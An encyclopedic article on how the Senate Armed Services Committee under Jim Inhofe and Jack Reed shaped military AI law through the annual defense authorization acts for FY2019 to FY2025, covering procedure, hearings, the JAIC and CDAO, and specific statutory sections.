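# Military AI in the Senate Armed Services Committee under Jim Inhofe and Jack Reed, 2018–2025

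## The committee, the annual defense bill and the two chairmen

The US Senate Armed Services Committee oversees the Department of Defense, military research and the military side of nuclear energy. The Senate created it in 1947 by merging its committees on naval and military affairs, and it had 25 to 27 members between 2018 and 2025. The committee and its House counterpart write the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets defense policy and authorizes defense spending. Congress has enacted one for every fiscal year since 1962. A fiscal year (FY) starts on 1 October of the previous calendar year, so Congress wrote the FY2022 act in 2021.

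Jim Inhofe, a Republican from Oklahoma, chaired the committee from September 2018 to February 2021. Jack Reed, a Democrat from Rhode Island, succeeded him and served until January 2025. In those years artificial intelligence became a regular subject of defense law, and most of that law went into the annual National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), largely for practical reasons. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold 2026), a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, describes the act as one of the few bills that Congress has to pass every year, which makes it the obvious place to put a proposal on military AI. The FY2025 act ran to 794 pages and authorized $883.7 billion. The chairman's own contribution to a bill that size is harder to determine than his title suggests, and it depends on procedure.

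### From budget request to law

According to the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), the cycle starts when the President submits a budget request, around the first Monday in February but sometimes later, and the Pentagon sends Congress proposals for new law. The committee then holds "posture" hearings, at which the secretary of defense and the heads of the military services defend the request, and subcommittees follow with narrower hearings. In *The National Defense Authorization Act* (2021), Mac Thornberry, who chaired the House committee from 2015 to 2019, recalls that a good share of the ideas there came from members' trips to bases and factories, briefings, and disputes left over from the year before.

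Next comes markup, the meeting at which members debate and amend a draft. The Senate committee has seven subcommittees. The two whose work is closest to AI are Cybersecurity, and Emerging Threats and Capabilities. Each subcommittee chair proposes a draft, or "mark", of that panel's part of the bill. The full committee then considers those parts along with the chairman's own mark, which covers subjects that belong to no single subcommittee: general defense policy, the organization of the Pentagon, the rules for buying equipment, and relations with foreign countries. A new AI office or a new rule for buying software can easily fall under the chairman's mark. The standard schedule puts markup in late April or May. Under Reed it ran later, and the committee approved the bill on 21 July in 2021 and in mid-June in 2022 and 2024.

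The House committee does this work in public. Thornberry says its sessions last twelve to twenty hours, with 300 to 400 amendments on file. The Senate committee generally works behind closed doors. Its report lists most roll-call votes, so outsiders can learn how senators voted on a contested amendment but not what they said about it.

Authorship is harder still to trace. The Senate committee usually works from a draft that nobody has yet introduced as a bill. As the Congressional Research Service's *The Committee Markup Process in the Senate* (2024) explains, amendments that pass in markup therefore go straight into the text, and the public database lists a single sponsor, normally the chairman, because he reports the bill to the Senate. An AI section from a junior member of the minority looks just like one from the chairman's staff. The sponsor line can also mislead about who was chairman.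 *US SB2987* (2018), an entry in the legislative tracking service LegiScan, lists Inhofe as the only sponsor of the FY2019 bill because he reported it on 5 June 2018, although he was not yet chairman.

The committee also publishes a written report with its bill, which lets it make requests of the Pentagon without putting them in the law. The Congressional Research Service's other *Defense Primer* (2025), on the layout of the NDAA, describes "directive report language", in which the committee tells a named official to do something by a certain date. This language has no legal force, but officials generally obey it, so a count of AI sections in the statutes will leave out some of what the committee asked for.

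On the House floor, members vote on a rule that fixes which amendments may be offered. Thornberry counts 355 amendments filed and 135 allowed for the FY2016 bill, compared with 752 filed and 407 allowed for FY2021. He attributes the increase to the shrinking number of other bills that pass. The Senate has no such rule and proceeds either by agreements to which every senator must consent or by cloture, a vote to limit debate that normally takes 60 of the 100 senators, so a single senator who objects can delay the bill for days.

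Both chambers must then pass identical text. Traditionally, a conference committee drawn mostly from the two armed services committees negotiates that text, which each chamber can accept or reject but not amend. The FY2019 bill shows how quickly this can happen. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2019 National Defense Authorization Act*, the House passed its version on 24 May 2018 and the Senate passed its own on 18 June. Both had approved the conference text by 1 August, and President Trump signed it on 13 August.

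Under Reed, the House and Senate mostly went without a formal conference. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *SASC, HASC Release Text of FY22 NDAA Agreement* describes a text based on a bill the House had passed 316 to 113 and a bill the Senate committee had approved 23 to 3 but the full Senate had not passed. The leaders of the two committees merged them in private talks. The Senate committee's *SASC and HASC Release Text of FY23 NDAA Agreement* and *SASC and HASC Release Text of FY25 NDAA Agreement* describe the same process a year later and again in 2024. The full Senate passed its own version first only for FY2024. So in three of Reed's four years, the Senate's opening position was the committee's text, unchanged by floor votes, although the negotiators also considered amendments that other senators had filed. This probably gave the committee's draft more weight.

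Congressional reporters call the four negotiators, the chairman and the senior minority member of each committee, the "Big Four". Bloomberg Government's *Top Republican Says Compromise Defense Policy Bill Out Next Week* (2025) uses the term for that year's talks. The practice predates Reed's leadership. Roll Call's *Defense Authorization Conferees Meet in Secret* (2013) describes such a meeting, which Inhofe attended as the senior Senate Republican. Carl Levin, then the committee's chairman, was later on the Senate subway with a binder marked for the "Big 4 Meeting".

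Finally, the President signs or vetoes the bill. Thornberry, writing before the end of 2020, counted five vetoes in 59 years, and each time Congress changed the bill and the President signed it. Trump issued the sixth veto in December 2020, rejecting the FY2021 bill chiefly because it ordered new names for bases that honored Confederates and left in place a legal protection for internet companies. Congress overrode him on 1 January 2021, the first time an NDAA became law over a veto.

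### What a chairman controls

A chairman's clearest power is over the agenda. He decides what the committee marks up and has the first say over which text members will amend. The starting text matters because provisions already in the draft stay unless a majority votes to remove them, and members need a majority to add new ones.

The chairman steers the committee's hearings, within limits. The *Senate Committee on Armed Services Rules of Procedure* (2023), which Reed had printed in the Congressional Record, lets the chairman call extra meetings after consulting the ranking member, the senior member of the minority party. He must also consult the ranking member before naming witnesses. Issuing a subpoena or sending a bill to the floor requires a majority of the committee. In 2021 and 2022 the committee had thirteen members from each party, so if everyone voted, Reed needed at least one Republican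 to send a defense bill to the floor. The committee approved the bill 23 to 3 in both years, which suggests that he was not trying to pass it with Democratic votes alone.

The chairman's third source of influence is his seat among the Big Four, where he can trade provisions, save some and let others drop. But he has to deal with a House chairman who has his own bill and is often from the other party. Inhofe negotiated the FY2020 and FY2021 acts with a Democratic House, and Reed negotiated the FY2024 and FY2025 acts with a Republican one.

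A chairman can do little when those talks stall, as they did in the autumn of 2019. Inhofe published a fallback, a "skinny" bill that would have extended essential authorities and covered pay, construction and procurement, and he planned to take it to the floor without going through his committee. It would presumably have left out most new policy, including on AI. Reed wanted to keep working on the full bill. "It would be a shame to lose that progress," he told reporters, according to the Association of Defense Communities' *Inhofe Releases Skinny NDAA* (2019). The association also reported Inhofe's later concession that "only leadership can clear up this logjam", meaning the party leaders of the two chambers. Congress eventually passed the full bill, and Trump signed it on 20 December, the date of the Office of the Federal Register's *Statement on Signing the National Defense Authorization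 Act for Fiscal Year 2020* (2019).

Because the NDAA reliably passes, members also use it to pass legislation that has little to do with the armed services committees, sometimes adding whole divisions. A civilian AI research program, largely the work of the House science committee, became law this way in the FY2021 act. A Senate chairman can also include provisions on subjects outside his committee's jurisdiction, because the Senate's rule against reporting amendments on other committees' subjects does not apply to an original bill. Senators who feel bypassed, however, may refuse to help move the bill on the floor.

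The NDAA does not provide money. It gives an agency legal authority to run a program, but the agency can draw funds from the Treasury only after an appropriation, which comes in a separate bill from a separate committee. An AI program may therefore be authorized in an NDAA, with a dollar figure beside it, and still have no money. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Authorization and Appropriations Bills* (2021) traces this arrangement to 1959, when the armed services committees, hoping to win back some control from the appropriators, secured a requirement that Congress authorize planes, missiles and ships before paying for them. The authorized figures are a fair guide to what Congress will spend, but they do not determine it. In late 2025, after Reed had given up the chair, the Senate bill stood $32 billion above the Pentagon's request, and the compromise came down to about $8 billion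 above it. Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House committee, pointed out that the appropriators would still have the last word, according to Breaking Defense's *Compromise NDAA released with bigger topline, funding for F/A-XX* (2025).

### Inhofe and Reed

Inhofe served in the Army in the 1950s and spent several terms in the House before entering the Senate in 1994. He was the committee's senior Republican in 2013 and 2014. When its chairman, John McCain of Arizona, went home for cancer treatment at the end of 2017, Inhofe ran the committee in his place. He formally became chairman on 6 September 2018, twelve days after McCain's death. His state has Tinker Air Force Base, a large aircraft repair depot, and the Army's artillery school at Fort Sill.

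Reed graduated from West Point in 1971 and spent eight years on active duty as an Army Ranger and paratrooper, the last two teaching at the academy. He left as a captain and went to Harvard Law School. Breaking Defense's *Chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee (SASC)* credits him with 24 years on the committee, repeats a description of him as "a quiet deal-maker", and notes that he also sat on the Appropriations Committee, which gave him a voice on spending as well as policy. His state, Rhode Island, has the Naval War College and a General Dynamics yard that works on submarines.

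Reed became the committee's ranking member in 2015, serving opposite McCain and then Inhofe. In February 2021, Reed became chairman and Inhofe became ranking member. By the time Inhofe left the Senate in January 2023, Republicans had already chosen Roger Wicker of Mississippi to succeed him as their senior member. Wicker became chairman in January 2025, and Reed became ranking member again.

| Act | Chairman | Ranking member | Became law | Public Law |
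|---|---|---|---|---|
| FY2019 | McCain (absent; Inhofe presiding) | Reed | 13 August 2018 | 115-232 |
| FY2020 | Inhofe | Reed | 20 December 2019 | 116-92 |
| FY2021 | Inhofe | Reed | 1 January 2021 | 116-283 |
| FY2022 | Reed | Inhofe | 27 December 2021 | 117-81 |
| FY2023 | Reed | Inhofe | 23 December 2022 | 117-263 |
| FY2024 | Reed | Wicker | 22 December 2023 | 118-31 |
| FY2025 | Reed | Wicker | 23 December 2024 | 118-159 |

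Congress often names an NDAA after a departing or ailing member, so the name on an act may not be that of the chairman who oversaw it. The James M. Inhofe act is the one for FY2023, which passed while Reed was chairman. The FY2021 act, Inhofe's last as chairman, is named after Thornberry. During work on the FY2019 act, McCain was still chairman, but Inhofe presided and Reed was the senior Democrat.

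### The strategy, the commissions and the AI offices

The 2018 National Defense Strategy (NDS), which the Pentagon issued that January under Defense Secretary James Mattis, made competition with China and Russia the main task of US defense, ahead of counterterrorism. Congress had already created a panel of outside experts, the NDS Commission, to review it. In November 2018, the commission published its assessment of the strategy and the funding behind it.

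In the FY2019 act, Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a body separate from the committee, to advise on AI in national security. Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, chaired the commission. It delivered its final report in March 2021, about a month after Reed took over the committee.

The Pentagon opened the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) in 2018 as the central office for getting AI into use across the military services. In 2022 it merged the JAIC with its data and digital-service offices to form the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). Congress has continued to give the CDAO work since then. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the FY2026 act puts the office's chief in charge of a team that must, by June 2027, write a standard method for assessing the AI models the Pentagon uses.

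## Inhofe: China's lead, readiness first, and the bills for 2019 to 2021

Inhofe believed that the United States was losing its military advantage over China and Russia, and he named AI as one of the fields where it had fallen behind. But he gave higher priority to steady budgets, working equipment, conventional weapons and changes to how the Pentagon buys things. Still, in the three defense bills passed while he chaired the committee, Congress wrote a legal definition of AI for the Pentagon and built up the JAIC.

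### Readiness before AI

Inhofe began his case with defense funding at a hearing on the NDS Commission's report on 27 November 2018, less than three months after he became chairman. *The Findings and Recommendations of the Commission on the National Defense Strategy* (2020), the committee's record of the hearing, shows that he read out the commission's figures on defense spending, which had fallen in constant dollars from $794 billion in FY2010 to $586 billion in FY2015. He said that at one point only 30 percent of the Army's brigade combat teams and 25 percent of its aviation brigades could deploy. If Congress failed to pay for the new strategy, he expected American casualties and possibly defeat in wars the country could have avoided.

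At the same meeting, the committee approved the JAIC's first director, Lieutenant General John Shanahan, without discussing him. Inhofe interrupted Reed's opening statement to hold a vote because enough senators were present, and Shanahan's name was second on a list of nearly 1,600 military nominations.

Inhofe spoke more directly about AI in early 2019, when he wrote in a Tulsa World article, quoted by The Washington Times (2019), that the country was falling behind in "hypersonic weapons, directed energy and AI" and in conventional forces. A few days later, a reporter asked him why the US military was doing so little about AI when China had a well-funded national plan. Inhofe answered that Russia and China were "in a better position than we are", according to Breaking Defense's *Artificial Intelligence*. Asked whether he would press for more money, he said, "To me, there are other things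 that need to be done first." He named artillery, citing warnings from two of the country's most senior generals that American guns no longer had an advantage, and the poor state of the aging F-18 fleet. The reporter concluded that the chairman would not push hard for AI. Inhofe had a home-state interest in artillery because of the school at Fort Sill, but the Army also ranked long-range fire as its first priority for modernization.

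He gave the fullest version of his argument in *SASC chairman* (2019), an essay for Defense News that December. China, he wrote, used to steal American technology and was now improving on it, and was "outpacing the U.S." in hypersonic weapons, AI and biotechnology. That was the essay's only mention of AI. His remedies began with software, which he called "foundational to military capability." He thought the Pentagon and its traditional contractors lagged in software in almost every way, and he pointed to failures in the Ford-class aircraft carrier, the F-35's logistics system and the ground controls for GPS. He then turned to missile production, shipbuilding, test ranges and supply chains, and complained that the Pentagon's bureaucracy had often made it "an impossible customer" for Silicon Valley.

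Inhofe did not say what this meant for AI. But military AI is mostly software, and a department that could not deliver a working maintenance system for its newest fighter would probably have wasted a good part of any large new AI budget.

Inhofe also complained about late budgets. "China is not waiting for us to get our act together," he said on 5 December 2019, while that year's defense bill was still stalled, according to *Strategic Threats, Ongoing Challenges, and National Defense Strategy Implementation* (2019), the transcript of a committee hearing. Late budgets affect AI too, because stopgap funding laws generally bar the Pentagon from starting new programs, and the JAIC was then about eighteen months old. He also said that over the last five years of the Obama administration, China had raised military spending by 83 percent while the United States cut its own by 25 percent. In June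 2020 he gave the same 83 percent for the period from 2009 to 2018, so the December comparison probably overstated China's pace.

On the day of the Breaking Defense interview, the Pentagon raised a serious objection to putting readiness first. In its first AI strategy, it warned that without adopting AI, the country would have "legacy systems irrelevant to the defense of our people". On that view, money spent repairing old equipment could buy a force ready for the wrong war. Wendy Anderson, a former Pentagon official who by then worked for an AI company, told Breaking Defense that the United States was losing the investment race "big time".

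Whether readiness or AI should come first depends largely on when one expects a war. If it might come within two or three years, working aircraft and longer-range guns matter more than algorithms still in development. If it is a decade or more away, a slow start on AI is the worse mistake. Inhofe wrote in his own essay that the country would likely face an enemy with superior weapons around 2030, which is far enough away to weaken the case for delaying AI.

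### The Pacific Deterrence Initiative

In *The Pacific Deterrence Initiative* (May 2020), Inhofe and Reed, the committee's chairman and ranking member, proposed a separate account in the FY2021 bill for deterring China, modeled on one that Congress had used for Europe since 2014. It would let Congress see what the Pentagon was spending in the region and steer money to neglected needs. They listed missile defenses for bases, airfields and ports, storage for fuel and munitions, and land-based long-range missiles. They argued that it did not matter how many F-35s the military bought if few were stationed in Asia and those few had poorly defended bases and nowhere else to land.

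Inhofe and Reed did not mention AI in the article. The omission is only weak evidence of their views on AI, because they were writing about bases and supplies and complaining that the Pentagon had favored new platforms over what those platforms need to fight. Still, the article shows that the committee's two leaders thought bases and supplies such as fuel were the most urgent need against China.

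The article did not include a dollar figure. Air Force Times reported that Indo-Pacific Command, the military headquarters for the region, had asked for $1.6 billion in FY2021 and another $18.46 billion over the next five years, and that Thornberry, then the senior Republican on the House committee, wanted $6 billion in the first year. Congress created the initiative in the FY2021 act.

Inhofe returned to these themes in a Senate speech on 25 June 2020. "Right now, we're outranged and outgunned by Russia and China," he said, and he praised the artillery work at Fort Sill. The National Interest's *Donald Trump Should Be Worried* put AI among the technologies in which congressional leaders feared falling behind, but it quoted Inhofe only on budgets, hypersonic weapons and artillery.

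### Ernst's hearing on Pentagon AI

Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, took up AI in more detail as chair of the Subcommittee on Emerging Threats and Capabilities. Her hearing on 12 March 2019 lasted 76 minutes, and four senators attended. The committee printed the record in 2021 as *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives Within the Department of Defense*. The witnesses were General Shanahan of the JAIC; Peter Highnam, deputy director of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-range research; and Michael Brown, director of the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military.

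Ernst asked who was coordinating all the work. Shanahan said that, by one count, 511 projects in FY2018 had AI as their main focus, and he could not say whether they served a common end. The JAIC was supposed to coordinate every AI project above $15 million a year. When Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, asked if that was happening, Shanahan said it was "not fully in place yet".

Gary Peters of Michigan, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, asked about the Pentagon's slow purchasing rules and whether the JAIC needed new powers. Shanahan said it did not at the moment, but he reserved the right to come back in a year and "make a different case". Jeanne Shaheen, a New Hampshire Democrat, asked how the United States would stop China from meeting its goal of leading in AI by 2030. Brown called for federal research, education and a sense of national purpose kept up for generations. He cited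 a finding that US defense had paid for a third of the world's research and development in the 1960s and now paid for 3.7 percent, so the military had to look to private companies. Shaheen added that turning away foreign students was not in the country's interest.

Peters also pressed the witnesses on ethics and asked whether they were consulting philosophers as well as engineers. Shanahan said that the algorithms in Project Maven, the Pentagon's program for analyzing surveillance imagery, were "light years away" from fully autonomous weapons, and that each had been tested before use. Highnam worried about biased training data and about fielding systems whose failures nobody yet understood. He brought pictures to illustrate such failures. After researchers added faint noise to a photograph of a panda, a trained system identified it with high confidence as a gibbon, and a small sticker on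 a stop sign led another system to read it as a speed limit sign.

Ernst finished with what she called the more mundane uses of AI and asked whether it could help the Pentagon pass an audit, which the Pentagon had never done. Shanahan thought it could. Highnam was more cautious in his written answers. He wrote that AI could speed up parts of the work, but that applying the accounting rules themselves was "well beyond current AI capabilities" in 2019.

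Highnam's evidence gives some support to Inhofe's order of priorities, although Inhofe never argued that the technology was immature. Shanahan's evidence counts against that order. Much of what the JAIC lacked, such as a list of the Pentagon's own projects and access to the services' data, would have cost little. Congress could provide it without cutting artillery funding, and most of the AI provisions of these years were similarly inexpensive.

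### The FY2019 act: an official, a definition and a commission

Congress had begun to legislate on military AI in the FY2019 act, which became law a few weeks before Inhofe formally took the chair. Section 238 gave the secretary of defense a year to name a senior official to coordinate the Pentagon's work on AI. That official had to write a strategic plan for developing and adopting AI, and to work with companies and universities, according to Inside Global Tech's *AI Update NDAA Renewal Addresses Uses and Implications of AI* (2018). The Washington think tank CNAS (2018) noted that the section also called for ethical and legal policies on AI and a review of what the department had already tried.

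Pentagon leaders ordered the creation of the JAIC in a memo of 27 June 2018, about seven weeks before Trump signed the act containing Section 238. Commentators sometimes wrongly credit the section with creating the center. Shanahan told Ernst's subcommittee that the department then borrowed language from the section to define the JAIC's job.

The section also contained a working definition of AI, and later defense acts refer back to it. A system or method counts as AI if it meets any one of five descriptions:

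1. It performs tasks in varying and unpredictable conditions without much human oversight, or it learns from experience and improves with data.
2. It solves tasks that call for human-like abilities such as perception, planning, communication or physical action.
3. Its designers meant it to think or act like a human, as with neural networks.
4. It is a set of techniques, machine learning among them, for approximating a cognitive task.
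5. Its designers meant it to act rationally, as with a software agent or robot that pursues goals.

In Aspen Digital's *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act*, Mark Dalton of the R Street Institute, a think tank, sees an advantage in this breadth because one official can oversee very different programs and new techniques will usually fit somewhere. But he thinks the definition is far too broad. The fourth description could cover basic statistical models, which makes it easy to relabel ordinary software as AI to win funding. The definition also sets no threshold for how much human oversight is "significant". This makes it hard to know what the Pentagon spends on AI, since the total depends on what officials choose to count.

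Section 1051 created the NSCAI, which had 15 members and $10 million, according to SDQuebec's *Googlers headline new commission on AI and national security* (2019). Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary, helped Schmidt lead it. An NSCAI overview (2020) gives the original deadlines as May 2019 for an interim report and October 2020 for the final one. Both reports came out five or six months late. In March 2020, the NSCAI (2020) published recommendations with draft legislation attached, while the armed services committees were still working on the FY2021 bill.

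The FY2019 act also authorized more money for Project Maven, an increase of 580 percent according to *Pentagon's Artificial Intelligence Programs Get Huge Boost in the NDAA* (Cassano, 2018).

### The FY2020 act: education and reports

Congress did less on AI the following year. Section 256 of the FY2020 act required a strategy for teaching service members about AI, according to *Modification to artificial intelligence education strategy* in AGORA, a database of AI laws. Section 260 required the Pentagon to report to Congress on the JAIC twice a year. Both ideas also appear in the House's draft, which the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 2500—FY20 National Defense* (2019) summarizes. Neither section gave the JAIC any new power, but the reports gave the committees regular information about the office, whose director had just told senators that he was still working out what the rest of the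 department was doing.

### The FY2021 act: a stronger JAIC

The FY2021 act went much further. Its main military AI provisions are sections 231 to 236, section 808 on buying, and section 1751 on hiring. AGORA's *FY2021 NDAA, Division A, Title II, Subtitle C* (2021) reproduces sections 231 to 236 in full.

Section 232 required the JAIC's director to report directly to the deputy secretary of defense instead of the Pentagon's chief information officer. The change lasted two years, and the deputy secretary could extend it by notifying Congress. The section also required the secretary to issue rules within 180 days that let the director find, use and share the military services' data and models. Under the 2018 law, the senior AI official had to carry out a list of duties "to the degree practicable", and the new act removed that qualification.

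Section 808 gave the JAIC its own authority to buy. Until then it had none, as C4ISRNET's *Congress wants to boost the prominence of Pentagon's AI center* (2020) pointed out, and it had to work through other offices. The provision began in the House bill, according to Wifcon's *Acquisition Authority of the Director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center*, which reprints it with the negotiators' note. It came with tight limits:

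- The JAIC could commit no more than $75 million a year to new contracts, from FY2021 to FY2025.
- It had to send Congress a plan and wait 30 days before using the authority, and then demonstrate a working result by 15 March 2022.
- The Pentagon had to give it at least ten full-time staff for the work, drawn from people it already employed.
- The authority ended on 1 October 2025.

The $75 million was a ceiling on what the JAIC could spend from its existing funds, and Congress added no money. It equaled roughly 0.01 percent of the bill's total of about $740 billion. Congress was evidently willing to let a young office try making its own purchases, but only on a small scale.

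Section 235 addressed the ethical questions Peters had raised. It gave the secretary 180 days to assess whether the Pentagon had the people, money and expertise to ensure the AI it bought was "ethically and responsibly developed", and then 30 days to brief Congress on the result. The section did not define ethical development or stop the Pentagon from buying AI in the meantime.

The remaining provisions were smaller. Stanford HAI's *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2021* (2021) describes the one on hiring.

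| Section | What it provided | Deadline or limit |
|---|---|---|
| 231 | More detail in the JAIC reports, on AI standards and on the careers of service members posted there | Added to the existing twice-yearly report |
| 233 | A board of outside experts to advise the JAIC, including on ethics | Annual reports to Congress through September 2024 |
| 234 | At least five uses of existing AI in management, such as audit and personnel | Briefing by 1 October 2021 |
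| 236 | An optional steering committee of senior officials on emerging technology | Ended 1 October 2024 |
| 1751 | New guidance on hiring AI and software specialists directly | 180 days |

Section 234 closely matches Ernst's interest in back-office work. Inside Global Tech also notes a yearly review by the service chiefs of their need for AI in electronic warfare. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Emerging Technologies Gain Support* (2021), however, describes the act as permission to "accelerate the weaponization" of AI and other new technologies, with support from both parties.

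Trump's veto of 23 December 2020 was unrelated to AI. The House voted 322 to 87 to override it on 28 December, and the Senate voted 81 to 13 to do the same on 1 January 2021.

The override also enacted the National AI Initiative Act, a civilian program attached to the defense bill. It set up a White House office to coordinate federal AI research, along with a committee of government agencies and another of outside advisers. Crowell & Moring's *Advancing America's Dominance in AI* (2021) puts the program's span at ten years. Related sections gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's standards laboratory, two years to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, and required a study of whether to build a shared national computing resource for researchers. According to Inside Global Tech, the act authorized $4.8 billion for the National Science Foundation,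 $1.2 billion for the Department of Energy and $400 million for the standards institute, all subject to later appropriations. These sums, for civilian agencies outside the committee's usual business, were the largest AI figures in Inhofe's last defense act and far exceeded the JAIC's.

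## Reed: faster adoption with safeguards, and the bills for 2022 to 2025

Jack Reed thought the Pentagon adopted new technology too slowly to stay ahead of China. He also came to believe that some uses of AI were so dangerous that Congress should restrict them by law. Safeguards such as testing and clear rules may get AI into service sooner, even though every review takes time, because commanders will not use a system they distrust. In 2021 Reed mostly talked about speed, and the AI sections of his first defense act mostly served that aim. The later acts added more safeguards, but he pursued his strictest limits in separate bills.

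### The February 2021 hearing

Reed's first open hearing as chairman, on 23 February 2021, was on emerging technology. He worried that the Pentagon was "not postured correctly" to invest in the right technologies or to adopt them early, according to the hearing record, *Emerging Technologies and Their Impact on National Security* (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2022). He wanted quantum computing, biotechnology, hypersonic weapons, 5G networks and AI to reach the forces "faster, much faster, than our peer adversaries", but conceded that the money would have to come from a budget that also paid for readiness and the existing force. Inhofe, who was delayed, agreed in a written statement that the country was already behind in some of these fields and that the Pentagon's processes and culture had to change.

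Eric Schmidt, whose AI commission was about to publish its final report, told the senators that the Pentagon treated software as a very low priority. He thought its problem was adopting technology, since much of what it needed was already on the commercial market. He blamed a budget process designed in the 1960s, which paid for basic research and finished weapons but provided little money for the prototypes in between. Schmidt also said China already matched the United States in some areas of AI and could overtake it within ten years.

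Schmidt wanted the Pentagon to raise its annual AI research spending from about $1.5 billion to at least $8 billion by 2025, and to put a team at each regional and functional command to build and deploy AI tools. He also proposed a new academy to train technologists for government.

Reed also argued for safeguards on practical grounds. He wrote that operators would not use an AI system that did not work predictably, and the public would not support it, so rushing could set adoption back. He called for continuous testing and warned that badly designed autonomous weapons could escalate a conflict.

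Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, argued that the country had no comprehensive strategy for using digital technology in its defense. He said two oceans no longer protected the country, because an enemy could use code to attack a power grid or water supply over the internet. He urged the committee to better protect civilian networks, get commercial technology to the military faster, invest in research and education, and work more closely with allies. He wanted the United States to lead with "moral authority and not the strength of technology alone".

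Smith had a commercial interest in the matter, and neither he nor Schmidt was likely to tell the committee that the Pentagon should buy less from technology companies. Smith praised two Microsoft projects, the augmented-reality goggles it was developing for the Army and JEDI, a large Pentagon cloud contract it had won. The Pentagon canceled JEDI that July after a long legal fight with Amazon. Smith's diagnosis could still be right, and Inhofe, who had no such commercial interest, had said much the same about software in 2019.

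### The FY2022 act: targets, contracts and data

Four sections of Reed's first defense act broadly followed this advice. Section 226 ordered the secretary of defense to review where AI could be useful in the department's equipment, processes and operations, and then to set performance objectives and ways to measure them. The review also had to cover shortages of skilled people, such as data scientists and software engineers. Congress had previously asked mainly for plans and reports. Performance objectives would let the committee hold officials to specific results, although the department would set those objectives itself.

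Section 227 required the Pentagon to change the Joint Common Foundation, a shared platform on which the JAIC let military offices build AI applications, so that those offices could contract more easily with leading commercial AI companies. As far as practicable, the companies were to sell under the simpler federal rules for commercial products. The Pentagon also had to help more companies qualify, for instance by addressing the security clearances and cyber requirements that keep smaller firms out.

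Section 232 allowed, but did not require, the Pentagon to run a pilot program that collected military data in shared repositories. Approved companies and public bodies could use the data to develop software that the department might later buy. The pilot was worth trying because a company cannot build a good tool for predicting engine failures, for example, without maintenance records.

Section 247 required the Pentagon to tell Congress whether it intended to carry out each recommendation it had received from Schmidt's commission, the NSCAI, and to give reasons if it did not. Schmidt had asked the committee to adopt all of the relevant recommendations. Congress did not go that far, but it made it harder for the Pentagon to ignore a recommendation without saying so.

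### The FY2023 act: new duties for the CDAO

By October 2022, Reed was calling China the primary threat and the only country with the economy and technology to mount a lasting challenge to the United States. In his *Floor Statement of U.S. Senator Jack Reed* (2022), he said American innovation had long produced the world's strongest military, but that "this advantage is not a given". The bill before the Senate therefore authorized more money for microelectronics, hypersonic weapons, cheap drones, cyber operations and AI.

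AI came last in that list, and Reed gave no figure for it. He spent more of the speech on munitions, Ukraine, nuclear forces and a 4.6 percent pay raise. The bill authorized $817 billion for the Pentagon and raised the total for defense by $45 billion, partly to cover inflation. The speech gives little reason to think AI was one of his main concerns that year.

The act's most important change to military AI was mostly administrative. After the JAIC merged into the CDAO, several laws still assigned duties to the JAIC, which no longer existed. Section 212 transferred those duties to the department's senior AI official, a role now held by the head of the CDAO. Without such a change, officials could have argued over whether the CDAO had inherited the JAIC's powers, including its authority to buy.

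The act also contained the Advancing American AI Act, which was mainly for civilian government. It called for guidance on how federal agencies should buy and use AI, including protections for privacy and civil rights, and required agencies to keep inventories of their AI uses. Gary Peters, who had pressed Pentagon witnesses on ethics in 2019, sponsored it as chairman of the Senate's homeland security committee. Reed deserves some credit for including such measures. He said in his speech that the package he was bringing to the floor included six major authorization bills from other committees.

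### The FY2024 act: a council, a bounty and a contest

In a talk at CNAS on 24 April 2023, Reed said that China had studied the American way of war for decades and had invested in ways to offset it, including AI, hypersonic weapons and systems for keeping US forces at a distance. He warned that the United States could lose influence without any fighting while it prepared for a war that never came. He also said that victory in an actual war with China might be Pyrrhic (CNAS, *Fireside Chat with Senator Jack Reed*, 2023).

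Reed singled out one military use of AI, Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a Pentagon plan to connect the sensors and weapons of all the services. AI would help forces find targets early and pass the information to whichever ship, aircraft or ground unit was best placed to fire. He wanted allies included quickly. When the moderator asked whether Congress would let the Pentagon retire older weapons to pay for new technology, Reed replied, "I don't think we have a choice," and cited the Navy's littoral combat ship as a system that had lost much of its relevance.

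He did not raise the dangers of AI in his prepared remarks that day, but the defense act that Congress passed in December addressed several of them. It established a CDAO governing council of senior officials from across the department to oversee policy on data and AI. The council was to issue guidance on ethical use, reduce unintended bias in algorithms and check that AI spending followed the department's ethical rules. This standing body went further than the FY2021 act, which had asked only for a one-time assessment of whether the Pentagon could buy AI ethically.

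Congress also told the CDAO to create a "bug bounty" program, which pays outsiders to find and report flaws, for large AI models that the Pentagon was building into its operations. Software companies have used such programs for years. Paying for a report usually costs less than discovering the flaw through an attack. The section did not require the Pentagon to use any of these AI models.

Another section set up a prize competition for technology to detect and watermark the output of generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or sound. A watermark is a hidden signal that identifies content as machine-made. The military has a fairly clear interest in this technology, since a forged video of a commander giving orders could do serious damage. Detection was probably the more useful half of the competition, because watermarks only help when the people making the content agree to add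 them, and a hostile intelligence service would not.

The act also required the Pentagon to notify the defense committees within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It is an internal policy, and the act left the secretary of defense free to rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

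### The FY2025 act: weapons reports and nuclear decisions

The last defense act of Reed's chairmanship focused more on the risk that AI could be stolen or misused. Section 225 made the CDAO's governing council responsible for identifying AI models that would endanger national security if an adversary obtained them, and for working out how to prevent that. Section 235 provided for trials of target recognition software, which picks out objects such as vehicles in sensor data. Trials matter because such software can do well on its training images but badly in smoke or snow or against camouflage.

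Section 1066 required a yearly report to Congress, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further action by a person. Under the FY2024 act, Congress would already learn of changes to the Pentagon's policy on these weapons. The yearly reports would also show how the Pentagon was applying that policy.

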